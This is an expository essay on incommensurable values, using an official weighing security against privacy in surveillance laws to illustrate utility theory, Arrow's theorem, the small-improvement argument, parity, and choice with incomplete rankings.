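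The ranking is complete and transitive, and the official can apply it by comparing security scores first and using privacy scores only to break ties, much as a dictionary orders words by their first letter and then their second. But it lacks continuity, which *Coordinate-free utility theory* (2025) lists with completeness and transitivity among the classical conditions for a utility function. In a continuous ranking, a state that is better than another stays better after a small enough change to either. Under lexical priority, a state with security 8 and privacy 7 is better than P, but any loss of security, however small, makes it worse than P. A complete ranking therefore doesn't require a common scale, or even a way to give each state a single number that represents only its place in the order.

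### Measuring gaps with lotteries

Von Neumann and Morgenstern measured how much better one state is than another by using lotteries, the method that fixed Bangkok's place between Amsterdam and Cardiff. They proved that a ranking of lotteries has such a measure if it meets four conditions. It must be complete and transitive. It must satisfy independence, which means that if lottery A is better than lottery B, then a coin toss between A and any third lottery is better than a coin toss between B and that third lottery, and likewise for any other odds. It must also satisfy a version of continuity, which means that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then some gamble between A and C is better than B and another is worse than B.

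If these conditions hold, we can assign a utility to every outcome so that the better of two lotteries always has the higher expected utility, which is the average of its outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities. We can compare gaps in utility, but we can't meaningfully call one state twice as good as another, because the zero point is arbitrary. Similarly, in Chang's example, 20°F is not twice as hot as 10°F.

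Lexical priority violates the continuity condition here too. Suppose the official judges lotteries by their average security and uses average privacy only to break ties. She prefers a certain state with security 8 and privacy 7 to P. But even a one-in-a-million chance of getting R instead lowers the average security below 8, so she has to choose P. *A Study of Lexicographic Expected Utility* shows that rankings like hers can be represented by giving each lottery a list of expected utilities instead of a single one, and comparing two lotteries at the first place where their lists differ.

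Chang argues that expected utility theory faces a problem if values share no unit, because the theory presupposes one. A defender can reply that von Neumann and Morgenstern construct a unit from a ranking of lotteries. This reply is correct, but it doesn't help the official, because their theorem shows how to measure a ranking that is already complete, and she is still trying to find one. If she can't say whether P is better than Q, she probably also can't say what odds would make a lottery between Q and R exactly as good as P.

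### When adding works

The simplest way to get an overall ranking is scalarisation with fixed weights. Counting each value for one half, the official gets these totals:

| State | Security | Privacy | Total with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 8 | 2 | 5 |
| Q | 3 | 7 | 5 |
| R | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| P+ | 8 | 2.5 | 5.25 |

If options P and Q tie on a single scale, then P+, a slightly improved version of P, beats both, because even the slightest improvement breaks a tie. Some philosophers find this implausible when the options are as different as P and Q, and so argue that such options don't tie at all.

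When there are three or more values, fixed weights also require that the trade-off between any two doesn't depend on the levels of the others, which completeness and transitivity don't guarantee. Suppose the official adds accountability, meaning how reliably the courts punish police who misuse the records. She would give up one point of privacy for one point of security if accountability is high, but would want three points of security if it is low. Privacy has the same weight as security in the first judgement and three times the weight in the second. No fixed weights can reflect both judgements, though neither is unreasonable.

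Fishburn treats additive utilities, where the utility of a whole is the sum of the utilities of its parts, separately from utility functions in general. An additive ranking need not put fixed weights on the scores. At least when both scores are above zero, multiplying security by privacy gives the same order as adding their logarithms, so the official's earlier ranking was additive after all. But an extra point of privacy counted for much more at P, where there is little privacy, than at Q. Fishburn imagines a company president who ranks combinations of next year's profit and market share, and draws curves through equally good combinations. With fixed weights, these curves would be straight, parallel lines, and the president would accept the same drop in profit for one more percentage point of market share whether the company had 10 per cent or 29.

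This can change which option wins. Suppose that someone proposes a compromise law, under which the police need a warrant except in emergencies, and that it leads to a state M with security 5 and privacy 4.5. Neither P nor Q beats M on both values. If we multiply the scores, M gets 22.5 and comes first. But with fixed weights, M never comes first. If *w* is the weight on security and 1 − *w* the weight on privacy, then:

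- P gets 2 + 6*w*
- Q gets 7 − 4*w*
- M gets 4.5 + 0.5*w*

M does at least as well as P only if *w* is at most about 0.45, and at least as well as Q only if *w* is at least about 0.56. No *w* meets both conditions, so one of the more extreme laws always ranks above M. An official who wants to avoid a very low score on either value therefore can't express that concern by adjusting the weights.

Chang has a more radical objection to adding. She thinks extra pleasure might not make a life better, even if everything else in it stayed the same, because the pleasure would then be out of balance. If she is right, a higher score on one value doesn't always improve the total, and no positive weights could be correct. That would also undermine easy comparisons such as P+ with P. The objection seems far-fetched for security and privacy, but more plausible for the parts of a good life.

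### Arrow's theorem with values in place of voters

Suppose the official no longer has scores, only an order of states for each value, so she doesn't know how large the gaps are. She also adds a third value, low cost. R is the cheapest because nobody pays for a decent database, and Q is the most expensive because it needs judges as well as a working database.

| Value | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
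| Security | P | Q | R |
| Privacy | Q | R | P |
| Low cost | R | P | Q |

She might compare the laws two at a time and prefer the one that does better on more of the three values. P beats Q on security and cost, Q beats R on security and privacy, and R beats P on privacy and cost. The result is a cycle, so whichever law she passes, another beats it by two values to one.

She could instead award three points for a first place, two for a second and one for a third. All three states then get 6 points. But if Parliament rules out R and she scores only P and Q, with two points for first place and one for second, P wins by 5 to 4. Removing R has changed how P compares with Q, although neither state has changed.

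In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that these failures are not due to bad luck in choosing a method. His theorem was about combining the preferences of voters, but the proof works equally well for values. It applies when there are at least three states and a finite number of values, and it asks for a method that meets these conditions:

- **Unrestricted orderings:** the method gives a complete and transitive overall ranking for any combination of orderings by the separate values.
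- **Agreement:** if X is above Y on every value, X is better than Y overall.
- **Independence:** the overall comparison of X and Y depends only on how each value orders those two.

Arrow proved that under any such method, one value is a dictator, meaning that X is better overall than Y whenever X ranks above Y on that value, however they rank on the others. The dictating value has lexical priority, since the others can affect the overall ranking of X and Y only when X and Y tie on it.

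The official's first two values, security and privacy, are enough to show how this happens, so cost can be left aside. Suppose her method makes P at least as good as Q. Q is above R on both values, so by agreement Q is better than R, and by transitivity P is better than R. But P is above R only on security. By independence, P must then be better than R whenever P is above R on security and R is above P on privacy, even if the difference in security is tiny and the difference in privacy is huge. If her method had put Q above P, a similar argument with different orderings would have given privacy this priority over security. Further steps of the same kind extend the priority from one pair of states to all pairs.

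The official needs a method that works for next year's laws on cameras, border checks and medical files as well as for P, Q and R, and a varied enough set of laws will produce most of the awkward combinations of orderings. This matters for the objection that the first condition is too strong. According to the objection, voters can hold any preferences, but the levels of security and privacy in a given state are fixed, so the method doesn't need to handle orderings that could never arise. That would be a good objection if she only ever had to rank P, Q and R.

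If she gives up completeness, she can rank one state above another only when it ranks higher on every value, and leave the other pairs unranked. If she wants to keep completeness without letting one value override all the others, she needs more information than the orderings contain. Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that measuring the gaps within each value separately is not enough. If nothing connects the units of the two scales, she could also score privacy from 0 to 100. Adding the scores would then give P 28 and Q 73, instead of 10 each. A ranking that must stay the same under every such change of units can't depend on how large the gaps are.

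The theorem no longer applies once the units are connected. If the official can say that one point of privacy is worth one point of security, a weighted sum gives a complete and transitive ranking that respects agreement, makes neither value a dictator, and compares any two states by their own scores alone. She could also compare levels instead of gaps, and judge each state by its lower score. Q then comes first with 3, ahead of P+ with 2.5, while P and R tie at 2. This method doesn't require her to say how much security a point of privacy is worth, but she does have to know that a privacy score of 2 is worse than a security score of 3.

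Both methods require her to compare values, which she may be unable to do precisely. If she can say only that a point of privacy is worth between half a point and two points of security, she can't rank P against Q with a weighted sum, because P has the higher sum if a point of privacy is worth less than one point of security, and Q does if it is worth more.

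## Are there options that cannot be ranked?

An official who has all the facts about her laws may still be unable to say whether P is better than Q, either because she can't find the answer or because there isn't one. The best-known argument that some pairs of options have no ranking starts from an example of Joseph Raz's. A person is equally suited to being a lawyer or a clarinettist, and neither career seems better than the other. Raz thought it would be a mistake to conclude that they are equally good.

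### The small-improvement argument

In Chang's version of the example, we raise the clarinettist's salary by ten dollars. The argument then runs:

1. The music career is neither better nor worse than the law career.
2. The music career is better with the extra ten dollars than without them.
3. Even with the extra ten dollars, the music career is not better than the law career.
4. So the two original careers are not equally good.

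If premise 1 and the conclusion are both true, the careers are incommensurable. Chang named this the small-improvement argument.

If the original careers were equally good, the better-paid music career would be better than the law career by transitivity, just as P+ must be better than Q if P and Q are equally good. That contradicts premise 3, so the original careers are not equally good. When two law jobs differ only in which side of the corridor the office is on, an extra ten dollars in pay makes one better than the other, but ten dollars doesn't seem to settle whether to be a lawyer or a musician.

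Decision theorists made a version of the argument before Raz did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces it to a hint by Leonard Savage in 1954 and a 1958 paper by Duncan Luce, which credits Howard Raiffa. Their version concerned what a person prefers, whereas Raz's concerned which career is better. The official can apply the same argument to P, P+ and Q.

The reasoning is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. Premise 2 is hard to deny, but premises 1 and 3 are less secure because both depend on our reluctance to rank options that differ in many ways.

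In *The case for comparability*, Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2022) suspect this style of argument proves too much. Suppose the chair of a hiring committee says two candidates have equally good CVs. A pedant could ask whether one more term of teaching would have made the first CV better than the second, and treat any hesitation as proof that the CVs aren't equally good. But the chair was only speaking roughly. Perhaps we also judge the two careers by a rough standard, on which they are equal, and switch to a finer one when somebody mentions ten dollars. No single standard would then make all three premises true.

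This explains the CVs well, but it doesn't seem to be enough for the careers. Once we use the finer standard, we should be able to say which career is better by that standard, but we still can't.

### Is there a ranking that we don't know?

Perhaps one career is better, or they are exactly equal, and we just don't know which. Suppose you can't tell which of two sealed jars of coins holds more money, even after a penny is added to one. If you treated "I can't say that this jar holds more" as "this jar doesn't hold more", you could use the small-improvement argument to reach the absurd conclusion that neither jar holds more and they don't hold the same amount. So the argument works only if premises 1 and 3 are based on more than our ignorance, and when someone chooses between two careers she has never tried, there is a lot she doesn't know about them.

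But counting the coins would settle the question about the jars, whereas we can imagine learning how every working day in each career would go and still being unable to rank the careers. The official's table already gives everything about the laws that matters to her, so she could be ignorant only of the right weight for privacy. On this view, there is an exact weight, perhaps 1.04 points of security for each point of privacy rather than 1.05, although nobody can say what makes it correct.

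That is hard to believe, but some philosophers hold a similar view about all vague words. They think every vague word has an exact boundary that we can't locate, so one cent can make the difference between a career that is good and one that isn't. Anyone who accepts hidden boundaries for "good" has little reason to reject them for "better".

### Vagueness

Most people prefer to say that "good" and "bald" have no exact boundaries. Some men are borderline cases, and counting their hairs wouldn't settle whether they are bald. Perhaps "better" is vague in the same way, and the two careers are a borderline case. It would then be indeterminate whether the music career is better, worse or equally good. If the careers were incommensurable, all three claims would be plainly false.

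The main attraction of this view is that, if vagueness can explain the hard cases, we don't need a further phenomenon, since everybody already accepts that words like "better" are vague. We can see how it might explain them by returning to the official, who can say only that a point of privacy is worth between half a point and two points of security. Suppose every weight in that range is an acceptable way of making "better" precise.

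| Worth of a privacy point, in security points | P | P+ | Q | Is premise 1 true (neither P nor Q is better)? | Is premise 3 true (P+ is not better than Q)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9 | 9.25 | 6.5 | No | No |
| 1 | 10 | 10.5 | 10 | Yes | No |
| 1.05 | 10.1 | 10.625 | 10.35 | No | No |
| 2 | 12 | 13 | 17 | No | Yes |

Premise 1 is true only if the weight is exactly 1, and premise 3 only if it is about 1.11 or more. Each premise is true on some acceptable weight, so neither is definitely false, but no weight makes both true. This fits the diagnosis by Dorr and colleagues that when we say neither option is better, we usually mean that neither is definitely better. On that weaker meaning, the premises are plausible but no longer prove that the options are incommensurable.

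A believer in incommensurability can use the same weights and reach the opposite verdict. She can hold that P is better than Q only if P comes out ahead on every acceptable weight. Then it is false that P is better and false that Q is better, and all the premises of the small-improvement argument are true. So the official can't decide between the two views just by studying her own weights.

Chang thinks that hard comparisons differ from borderline cases. We may call a borderline bald man bald or not bald as we please, and people who choose differently have nothing serious to argue about. But after we have listed the acceptable ways to compare two careers, we still want to know which comparison is right, and people who give different answers have a real disagreement.

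Dorr and colleagues reply with a row of careers that alternates between law and music and rises gradually from bad to good. Each career seems neither better nor worse than the next. We would hesitate to say of any two neighbours that the later career is good and the earlier one isn't. But there must be such a pair, because the row starts with a bad career and ends with a good one. This is typical of vague words, yet nobody would decide which careers are good by drawing a line at random. The reply seems right. Vague questions about value can be serious, so Chang's test doesn't rule out vagueness, though this doesn't prove that vagueness explains every hard case.

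### Broome's collapsing principle

John Broome tried to prove that vagueness leaves no room for incommensurability. His proof relies on what he calls the collapsing principle. Applied to "better", the principle is that if "Y is better than X" is false and "X is better than Y" is not false, then X is better than Y. The rationale is that X has an advantage over Y because only the claim that Y is better is false.

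We can see how the proof works by comparing one law career with a series of music careers, each slightly better than the one before.

1. The law career is better than the dismal music careers at the bottom of the row and worse than the glittering ones at the top.
2. Suppose that somewhere in the middle are music careers incommensurable with the law career. It is false that they are better than it, and false that it is better than them.
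3. Suppose also that "better" is vague, so that a little higher up are music careers for which it is indeterminate whether they are better than the law career. It is still false that the law career is better than these, because they are improvements on the careers in step 2.
4. The collapsing principle now applies. It is false that the law career is better, and not false that the music career is better, so the music career is better.
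5. But step 3 made it indeterminate whether the music career is better. So there can be no such indeterminate careers, and a single small improvement must take us straight from "incommensurable" to "better".

The same reasoning makes the lower edge of the middle zone sharp. Broome doesn't believe the edges could be that sharp, so he concludes that the middle zone contains only vagueness. The principle doesn't create sharp edges in that case, because for a borderline career it isn't false that the law career is better.

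Dorr and colleagues agree with Broome's conclusion but reject his principle because of a counterexample about weight. Sculptors are enlarging a bronze statue by soldering a crown onto it. The work is half done, and it is indeterminate whether the crown is part of the statue yet. So if the original bronze weighs, say, 100 kilograms and the crown 5, it is indeterminate whether the statue weighs 100 kilograms or 105.

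It is false that the original bronze, which weighs 100 kilograms, is heavier than the statue, and not false that the statue is heavier than the original bronze. The collapsing principle therefore implies that the statue weighs more than 100 kilograms. It is also false that the statue is heavier than the bronze and crown together, which weigh 105 kilograms, and not false that the bronze and crown are heavier than the statue. So the principle also implies that the statue weighs less than 105 kilograms. Together, these results mean that only some of the crown is part of the statue, and nothing in the story supports that. Nobody thinks that weights are incommensurable, so the principle must be wrong.

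Carlson (2004) also calls the principle dubious in *Broome's argument against value incomparability*. Other philosophers have tried to repair it, with little agreement. Broome needed the principle only to rule out a mixture of vagueness and incommensurability, so the view that hard cases are vague doesn't depend on it. Without the principle, some careers could be incommensurable and others borderline cases of incommensurability. Raz accepted that both happen.

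### Incomparability

Raz accepted the premises. If one option can compare with another only as better, worse or equally good, and none of these holds between the two careers, then the careers are incomparable.

This view draws support from cases in which there is no apparent basis for weighing one consideration against another. The economist John Maynard Keynes described three sets of experiments, each meant to establish a different generalisation. The first set has the most experiments, the second has the most carefully varied conditions, and the third supports the generalisation with the widest scope. Keynes thought that there was surely no answer to the question of which generalisation is most probable. Any exact rule for weighing the number of experiments against their variety would seem arbitrary.

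Chang (1997), in *Incomparability and Practical Reason*, argues that no bearers of value are incomparable. We can often compare very different things easily when one is much better. For example, a brilliant career in law is better than a dismal one in music. If a brilliant career in law were incomparable with a good one in music, it would be odd for the two to become comparable as soon as the music career got bad enough.

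But incomparability doesn't have to cover every pair of options that involve the same values. Suppose that P is better than Q only if it scores higher at every weight from half to two. P and Q are then unranked, but if P's privacy score rose from 2 to 7, P would clearly be better. Someone who believes in incomparability can likewise say that two careers are unranked only when the advantages of each are of roughly similar importance.

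In a talk at Stockholm University, the philosopher Chrisoula Andreou considered a stronger argument, which relies on a huge improvement instead of a small one. If even a huge improvement to one option leaves it no better than the other, it is much harder to say that the two were nearly level. Andreou thinks there is probably a way around this argument too, but she concludes from it that incomparability, if it exists, may come from a single option that we can't classify as positive, negative or fairly neutral. Neither of the two careers is like that, since both are clearly good.

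### Parity and the chaining argument

Chang accepts the small-improvement argument but thinks that "better", "worse" and "equally good" are not the only ways to compare. She asks us to compare Mozart with Michelangelo for creativity. Neither was less creative than the other, and they worked in such different fields that it would be wrong to call them exactly equal. Yet it doesn't seem that nothing can be said about how they compare. Her chaining argument is meant to establish this last point:

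1. Imagine a sculptor so bad that Mozart is clearly more creative. Mozart is therefore comparable with him.
2. Between this sculptor and Michelangelo, imagine a row of sculptors, each slightly more creative than the last in one respect.
3. When two artists are as different as a composer and a sculptor, a small change in one respect can't make them incomparable if they were comparable before.
4. So Mozart is comparable with every sculptor in the row, including Michelangelo.

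Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable, but neither is better and they are not equally good. They must therefore stand in a fourth relation, which Chang calls parity.

The usual objection is that step 3 is a sorites, like the ancient argument that removing one grain never stops a heap of sand from being a heap, so a single grain is a heap. If "more creative" replaces "comparable", the argument becomes that Mozart is more creative than the bad sculptor, a small change in one respect can't end his lead, and so he is more creative than Michelangelo. Chang must reject that argument because she thinks neither man was more creative, so she needs to explain why small changes can end a lead but not comparability.

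She could say that moving from "better" to "on a par" is a modest change, while moving from "better" to no relation at all is drastic. That has some appeal, but logic alone doesn't establish it. Suppose privacy stays at 2 while security rises from 3 towards P's score of 8, and a point of privacy is still worth between half a point and two points of security. At first the state is worse than Q on every weight. Once security passes 5.5, the state is better than Q on the lowest weight for privacy, but not on the highest. A tiny improvement has ended the clear ranking. We could call the new relation parity or incomparability, and only someone who already accepts step 3 has to call it parity.

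Derek Parfit made a similar proposal using the example of a literary prize. Of two candidates, a poet and a novelist, neither is worse than the other, and a second poet is slightly better than the first. Parfit thought that the second poet need not be better than the novelist, because poets and novelists are only imprecisely comparable. On his view, this imprecision is "part of what we would know if we knew the full facts," rather than vagueness or ignorance. His proposal captures the sense that some comparisons are rough by nature. It is less clear what "imprecisely equal" means, or whether it differs from parity.

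Wlodek Rabinowicz's *Modeling Parity and Incomparability* offers a more exact account, building on Joshua Gert's suggestion that comparisons of value are claims about which preferences are reasonable. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, X is better than Y if reason requires us to prefer X, and the two are on a par if reason permits us to prefer either.

This explains the careers example. Reason requires us to prefer the music career with the extra ten dollars to the one without. But one person may prefer law to both versions of the music career, and another may prefer both versions to law, without either making a mistake.

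The account allows many more relations. Someone comparing X and Y can prefer X, prefer Y, be indifferent, or have no attitude that ranks them. Each of these four responses is either permissible or not, which gives 16 combinations, or 15 if at least one response must be permissible. Rabinowicz regards these combinations only as logical possibilities.

Dorr and colleagues object that Rabinowicz's account breaks the ordinary link between "better" and "at least as good as". He counts X as at least as good as Y if reason requires us either to prefer X or to be indifferent. Suppose reason permits both responses and no others. Then X is at least as good as Y but not the other way round, so X is better by the definition this report has used. But reason doesn't require us to prefer X, so X is not better on Rabinowicz's account. Rabinowicz seems willing to accept this. Someone who isn't could keep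 his account of parity only by denying that reason ever permits exactly those two responses, or by defining "at least as good as" differently.

### The case for full comparability

If hard comparisons are vague or unknowable, one of the three ordinary relations may still hold between every pair of options. Dorr and colleagues argue that one must, because of how comparative words work. Under the principle they call Comparability, if two things are each at least as good as themselves, then one is at least as good as the other. They apply the same principle to "healthier", "funnier" and every other comparative. The condition excludes things that don't have the quality to any degree, so the principle doesn't imply that either the number five or the number six is at least as blue as the other.

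Their first argument comes from everyday inferences. If Taylor's paper isn't as good as Kyle's, it seems to follow that Kyle's is better. But if the papers could be incommensurable, the premise could be true and the conclusion false. We don't make this kind of inference with every relation. My carburettor isn't part of your computer, but nobody infers from this that your computer is part of my carburettor.

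An opponent might say that the inference sounds good only because people who compare two papers already take for granted that the papers are comparable. Dorr and colleagues answer that we don't seem to take this for granted. Suppose Taylor's paper is better written but less accurate than Kyle's. A teacher can say that even if Taylor's paper is as good as Kyle's, Taylor won't get more than an A minus. The remark sounds fine, and nobody would object that the teacher had no right to assume the papers are comparable.

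Their second argument is that incomparability conflicts with Strong Monotonicity, the obvious-sounding principle that anything good is better than anything that isn't good. Suppose the music career is just short of being good, the extra ten dollars make it good, and the law career is incomparable with both versions. If the law career is good, it is better than the original music career, and if it isn't, the better-paid music career is better than it. Either way, the law career is comparable with one of the two versions.

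So no option can be incomparable with options on both sides of the line between good and not good. It seems arbitrary for incomparability to stop at that line, because weighing law against music is no easier near it than elsewhere. The same reasoning applies to "very good", "extremely good" and "among the best". We can draw those lines in many places, and each new line leaves less room for incomparability.

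*In defense of value incomparability* (Carlson and Risberg 2025) replies directly to the arguments from Strong Monotonicity and maintains that incomparability is still possible. The principle could fail under the official's weights, for example. Suppose a state counts as good if and only if its weighted average is at least 5 on every acceptable weight. A state that scores 5 on both security and privacy is good. P is not, because its average falls to 4 when privacy counts twice as much as security. But P's average is 6 when security counts twice as much as privacy, so the good state doesn't beat P on every weight and therefore isn't better than P.

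This is consistent, but it sounds very odd to say that one law is good, another isn't, and the good one is no better. A defender of vagueness avoids this by calling P a borderline case of a good state.

In a companion paper, Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl use Comparability to argue that everyone has complete preferences and that there is almost always exactly one thing a person ought to do. They acknowledge that some readers will treat these conclusions as further reasons to reject Comparability.

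We can also learn only so much from the word "better". Logicians call one theory stronger than another when the first entails the second but not the reverse, which leaves many pairs of theories unranked. Dorr and colleagues reply that this is a technical use of "stronger", not the ordinary comparative. That may be right, but the official could likewise define a technical relation, "ahead on every acceptable weight", and use it to compare laws. This relation would leave some pairs of laws unranked even if the ordinary word "better" does not. On Dorr and colleagues' view, there is a truth about whether P is better than Q, but the official may have no way to discover it.

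The linguistic evidence makes incommensurability harder to defend than the careers example alone suggests, and vagueness explains most of the same judgements with fewer assumptions. But the official still has no ranking of P and Q to act on, whether the reason is ignorance, vagueness, parity or incomparability. What she may choose depends partly on which of these it is.

### Arguments from particular values

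Before philosophers focused on the small-improvement argument, they usually argued for incommensurability by appealing to the nature of particular values. None of these older arguments establishes incommensurability on its own.

Isaiah Berlin argued that human values are many and that they conflict. If one law promotes equality and another promotes liberty, there may be no answer to which is better overall. Pluralism makes incommensurability possible, and even two independent values are enough for that. Henry Sidgwick, for example, thought that duty and self-interest rest on principles that don't reduce to each other. But a person can believe in many values and still rank every option, so we need a further reason to think that the values can't be weighed against each other.

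Raz gave a reason to think that companionship and money cannot be ranked against each other. Most people would be indignant if someone offered them a large sum to leave their spouse for a month. Raz thought this is partly because refusing to put a price on companionship is part of what makes a person capable of it. He denied that companionship is worth more than any sum, because then people who gave it up for money would be acting against reason, and he thought they were not. In his view, they have chosen a different kind of life, which may be fulfilling in other ways.

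Chang objects that whether the two goods are incommensurable would then depend on which social conventions a person has joined. The argument also has a second problem. Even if Raz is right that a good husband must believe that no exchange rate exists between his marriage and money, it follows only that husbands who look for one are bad husbands. A rate could still exist, so his example is better evidence about what loyalty requires than about value.

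Elizabeth Anderson argued that many comparisons have no point, and that a comparison without a practical point is neither true nor false. She gave three kinds of case:

- Ranking every work of art by its overall merit would be boring and foolish.
- On a free Sunday afternoon, it makes sense to follow a whim instead of working out which activity is best.
- If you could save your dying mother only by giving up a friendship, you should think about what you owe to each person, without comparing the value of the two relationships.

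Chang answers each of these arguments. We sometimes have to make comparisons that are usually pointless, as a curator would if she could carry only one painting out of a burning museum. Few choices are like the free Sunday. And Anderson's treatment of the mother and the friend assumes that comparable goods must share some valuable property, but they need not.

Even if Anderson is right, she has not shown that these goods are incommensurable in the sense used here. They would be incommensurable only if it were false that one is better than, worse than or as good as the other, and on her account these claims are neither true nor false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore classes her view as a form of indeterminacy.

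Some of the older examples are moral dilemmas. In *Sophie's Choice*, a guard at a Nazi concentration camp forces a mother to choose which of her two children will live. If she refuses, both will die. Whatever she does, she fails someone she ought to protect. This doesn't show that the options are incommensurable, because they may be exactly equally bad, with an equally strong duty to each child. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong calls such dilemmas symmetrical.

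Her anguish isn't evidence of incommensurability either. James Griffin pointed out that people confuse incommensurability with irreplaceable loss, which occurs when nothing in the chosen option replaces what we gave up in the other. We can regret such a loss even when the ranking is complete and clear. You may prefer two scoops of vanilla ice cream to one of chocolate and still miss the chocolate, but you wouldn't miss one scoop of vanilla if you had chosen two.

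Jean-Paul Sartre described a harder case. A student in wartime France had to choose between joining the Free French Forces in England and staying with his mother, who needed him. The options serve different values, so there is less reason to expect a tie. Much of his distress could still come from losing something irreplaceable, because neither patriotism nor devotion to his mother makes up for the other.

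To test whether the options facing Sartre's student are incommensurable, we have to set aside how he feels and ask whether a small improvement to one option would make it the better one. If neither option is better to begin with, but a slightly safer route to England would make going there better, the two were tied. If the safer route wouldn't make going there better, his case is like that of Raz's lawyer and clarinettist and supports incommensurability to the same degree. Anyone who thinks that their careers are only a borderline case of "better" can say the same about his choice.

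## Choosing with an incomplete ranking

Suppose that the official never finds a ranking of P and Q. If consequentialism can't guide her without one, then anyone who accepts consequentialism must accept commensurability as well. Sierra and colleagues assert this in a footnote, and an argument for it might run like this:

1. In every choice, at least one action is right.
2. An action is right only if its outcome is best, meaning at least as good as the outcome of every alternative.
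3. So in every choice, at least one outcome is best.
4. If P and Q are the only outcomes available, one of them must therefore be at least as good as the other.
5. The same goes for any other pair, so the ranking of outcomes is complete.
6. P is ahead on security and Q on privacy, so a complete ranking has to weigh the two values against each other.

The conclusion follows if any two outcomes could be the only ones available. A consequentialist could deny premise 1 and say that the government acts wrongly whichever law it passes. But it would be hard to say what the government did wrong, since it didn't pass up a better outcome.

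Premise 2 is easier to reject. A satisficer only needs to know whether P is good enough. A scalar consequentialist can call Q better than R and make no claim about P and Q. Even maximisers often say instead that an action is right if no alternative has a better outcome. With a complete ranking, this makes no difference, because if Y is not better than X, then X is at least as good as Y. An outcome with no better alternative is therefore at least as good as every alternative, which makes it best. But if P and Q are incommensurable, neither is best, even though neither has a better alternative.

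### Best options and maximal options

Sen (2016), in *Reason and Justice*, calls an option maximal if no alternative is better. Every best option is maximal, but a maximal option need not be best.

Sen illustrates the difference with the old philosophical story of Buridan's ass, a donkey that starves to death between two haystacks. On a common reading, the ass finds the haystacks equally good. Sen thinks this makes it more foolish than necessary, because both haystacks are then best and it would lose nothing by choosing either. He prefers a version in which one haystack is probably bigger or tastier, but the ass can't work out which. If it insists on identifying the best option before eating, it will starve. But it knows that each haystack is better than starving, and it can't identify any option better than either haystack, so it has good reason to start eating one of them.

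The ass's ranking is incomplete because it hasn't found the answer. Sen calls this tentative incompleteness, and contrasts it with assertive incompleteness, where someone has finished reasoning and concluded that neither option is at least as good as the other. He imagines a man called Ashraf who can prevent only one of two attacks planned by a terrorist group. One would destroy the historic city of Nineveh without killing anyone, and the other would kill a thousand people somewhere else. In Sen's view, Ashraf could reason perfectly well and still leave the two unranked, though he would be sure that losing Nineveh is better than losing the whole of Syria. He may then prevent either attack, but he has no excuse for doing nothing.

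Governments often face the tentative kind of incompleteness. Sen (1997) points out in *Maximization and the Act of Choice* that people may have to choose before they have finished judging. If Parliament votes tomorrow, the official can't think for another year. But the maximal rule changes slightly when the incompleteness is tentative. If one haystack really is better, the other isn't maximal, even if the ass hasn't worked out which is which. The ass can therefore only look for an option that it doesn't know to be worse than another.

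A finite set of options always has a maximal one, as long as "better than" has no cycles. If you start with any option and repeatedly move to a better one, you can never return to an option you have left, because your moves would then form a cycle. Since there are only finitely many options, you must eventually reach one that no alternative is better than, and that option is maximal.

This proof doesn't assume that every pair can be ranked, but it needs both of its conditions. When the official compared laws by counting how many values favoured each, the comparisons formed a cycle, so no law was maximal. If a donor can give any whole number of pounds, and a larger gift is always better, no gift is maximal. The donor's ranking is complete, so even a complete ranking doesn't guarantee a best option when there are infinitely many options.

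### Ranking by a set of utility functions

A set of utility functions can represent an incomplete ranking, although no single function can. On this approach, X is at least as good as Y if and only if every function in the set gives X at least as high a number as Y. If some functions give X the higher number and others give Y the higher number, X and Y are incommensurable.

Suppose the official has decided that security deserves between 0.4 and 0.6 of the total weight, with the rest going to privacy, but can't narrow the range further. Each weight in the range gives her one utility function, a weighted average of the security and privacy scores.

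| State | Security 0.4, privacy 0.6 | Security 0.5, privacy 0.5 | Security 0.6, privacy 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 4.4 | 5 | 5.6 |
| Q | 5.4 | 5 | 4.6 |
| R | 4.4 | 4 | 3.6 |
| P+ | 4.7 | 5.25 | 5.8 |

P is ahead of Q when security's weight is above 0.5 and behind when it is below, so P and Q are incommensurable. P+ is ahead of P at every weight and so better than P, but it is ahead of Q only when security's weight is above about 0.47, so it isn't better than Q. This is the pattern in the small-improvement argument.

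R scores exactly one point lower than Q on every weight, so the official can eliminate it. If she has to choose among P, Q and R, P and Q are both maximal and neither is best. If P+ is also available, she can eliminate P and may choose P+ or Q.

She only needs to calculate the totals for security weights of 0.4 and 0.6. As the weight on security rises, the gap between any two states' totals changes at a constant rate, so a state whose total is at least as high as another's at both ends of the range also has at least as high a total everywhere in between. Together, these two functions therefore give the same ranking as the infinitely many functions in the range.

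P and R tie at a weight of 0.4, and P is ahead at every other weight. P is therefore at least as good as R, but R is not at least as good as P, so P is better. An official who used only the function for 0.4 would see a tie, and might pass the law that leads to R even though P was available. To avoid this, every function in the set would have to rank P strictly above R. Evren (2012), in *Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations*, works out which incomplete preferences over lotteries have a compact set of functions with this property.

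Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, consider a person whose preferences over lotteries meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions except for completeness, with a slightly stronger version of continuity. They prove that if the set of prizes is compact, a technical condition that every finite set meets, there is a set of utility functions such that she ranks one lottery at least as high as another exactly when the first has at least as high an expected utility on every function. Different sets can represent the same preferences, just as the functions for 0.4 and 0.6 can replace the whole range, but the set is unique apart from differences of this kind.

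The compromise law leads to a state M with security 5 and privacy 4.5. On security weights of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, M's totals are 4.7, 4.75 and 4.8. Neither P nor Q is better than M, because M is ahead of P at 0.4 and ahead of Q at 0.6. But if the official's totals also serve as her utilities for lotteries, a coin toss between P and Q has expected utilities of 4.9, 5 and 5.1, so she can judge it better than M on every weight without ranking P against Q.

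### Pareto dominance

An official who can't say anything about the relative importance of security and privacy has to allow every weight from 0 to 1. One state is then at least as good as another if and only if it scores at least as high on both values. It must score at least as high on each because the weights 0 and 1 each count only one value, and if it does, its weighted average is at least as high whatever the weight.

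A state that scores at least as high as another on every value, and higher on at least one, Pareto-dominates it. Q dominates R and P+ dominates P. But P doesn't dominate R, because R is ahead whenever the weight on security is below 0.4. Narrowing the range of weights to between 0.4 and 0.6 made P better than R, and narrowing it to a single weight would rank every pair.

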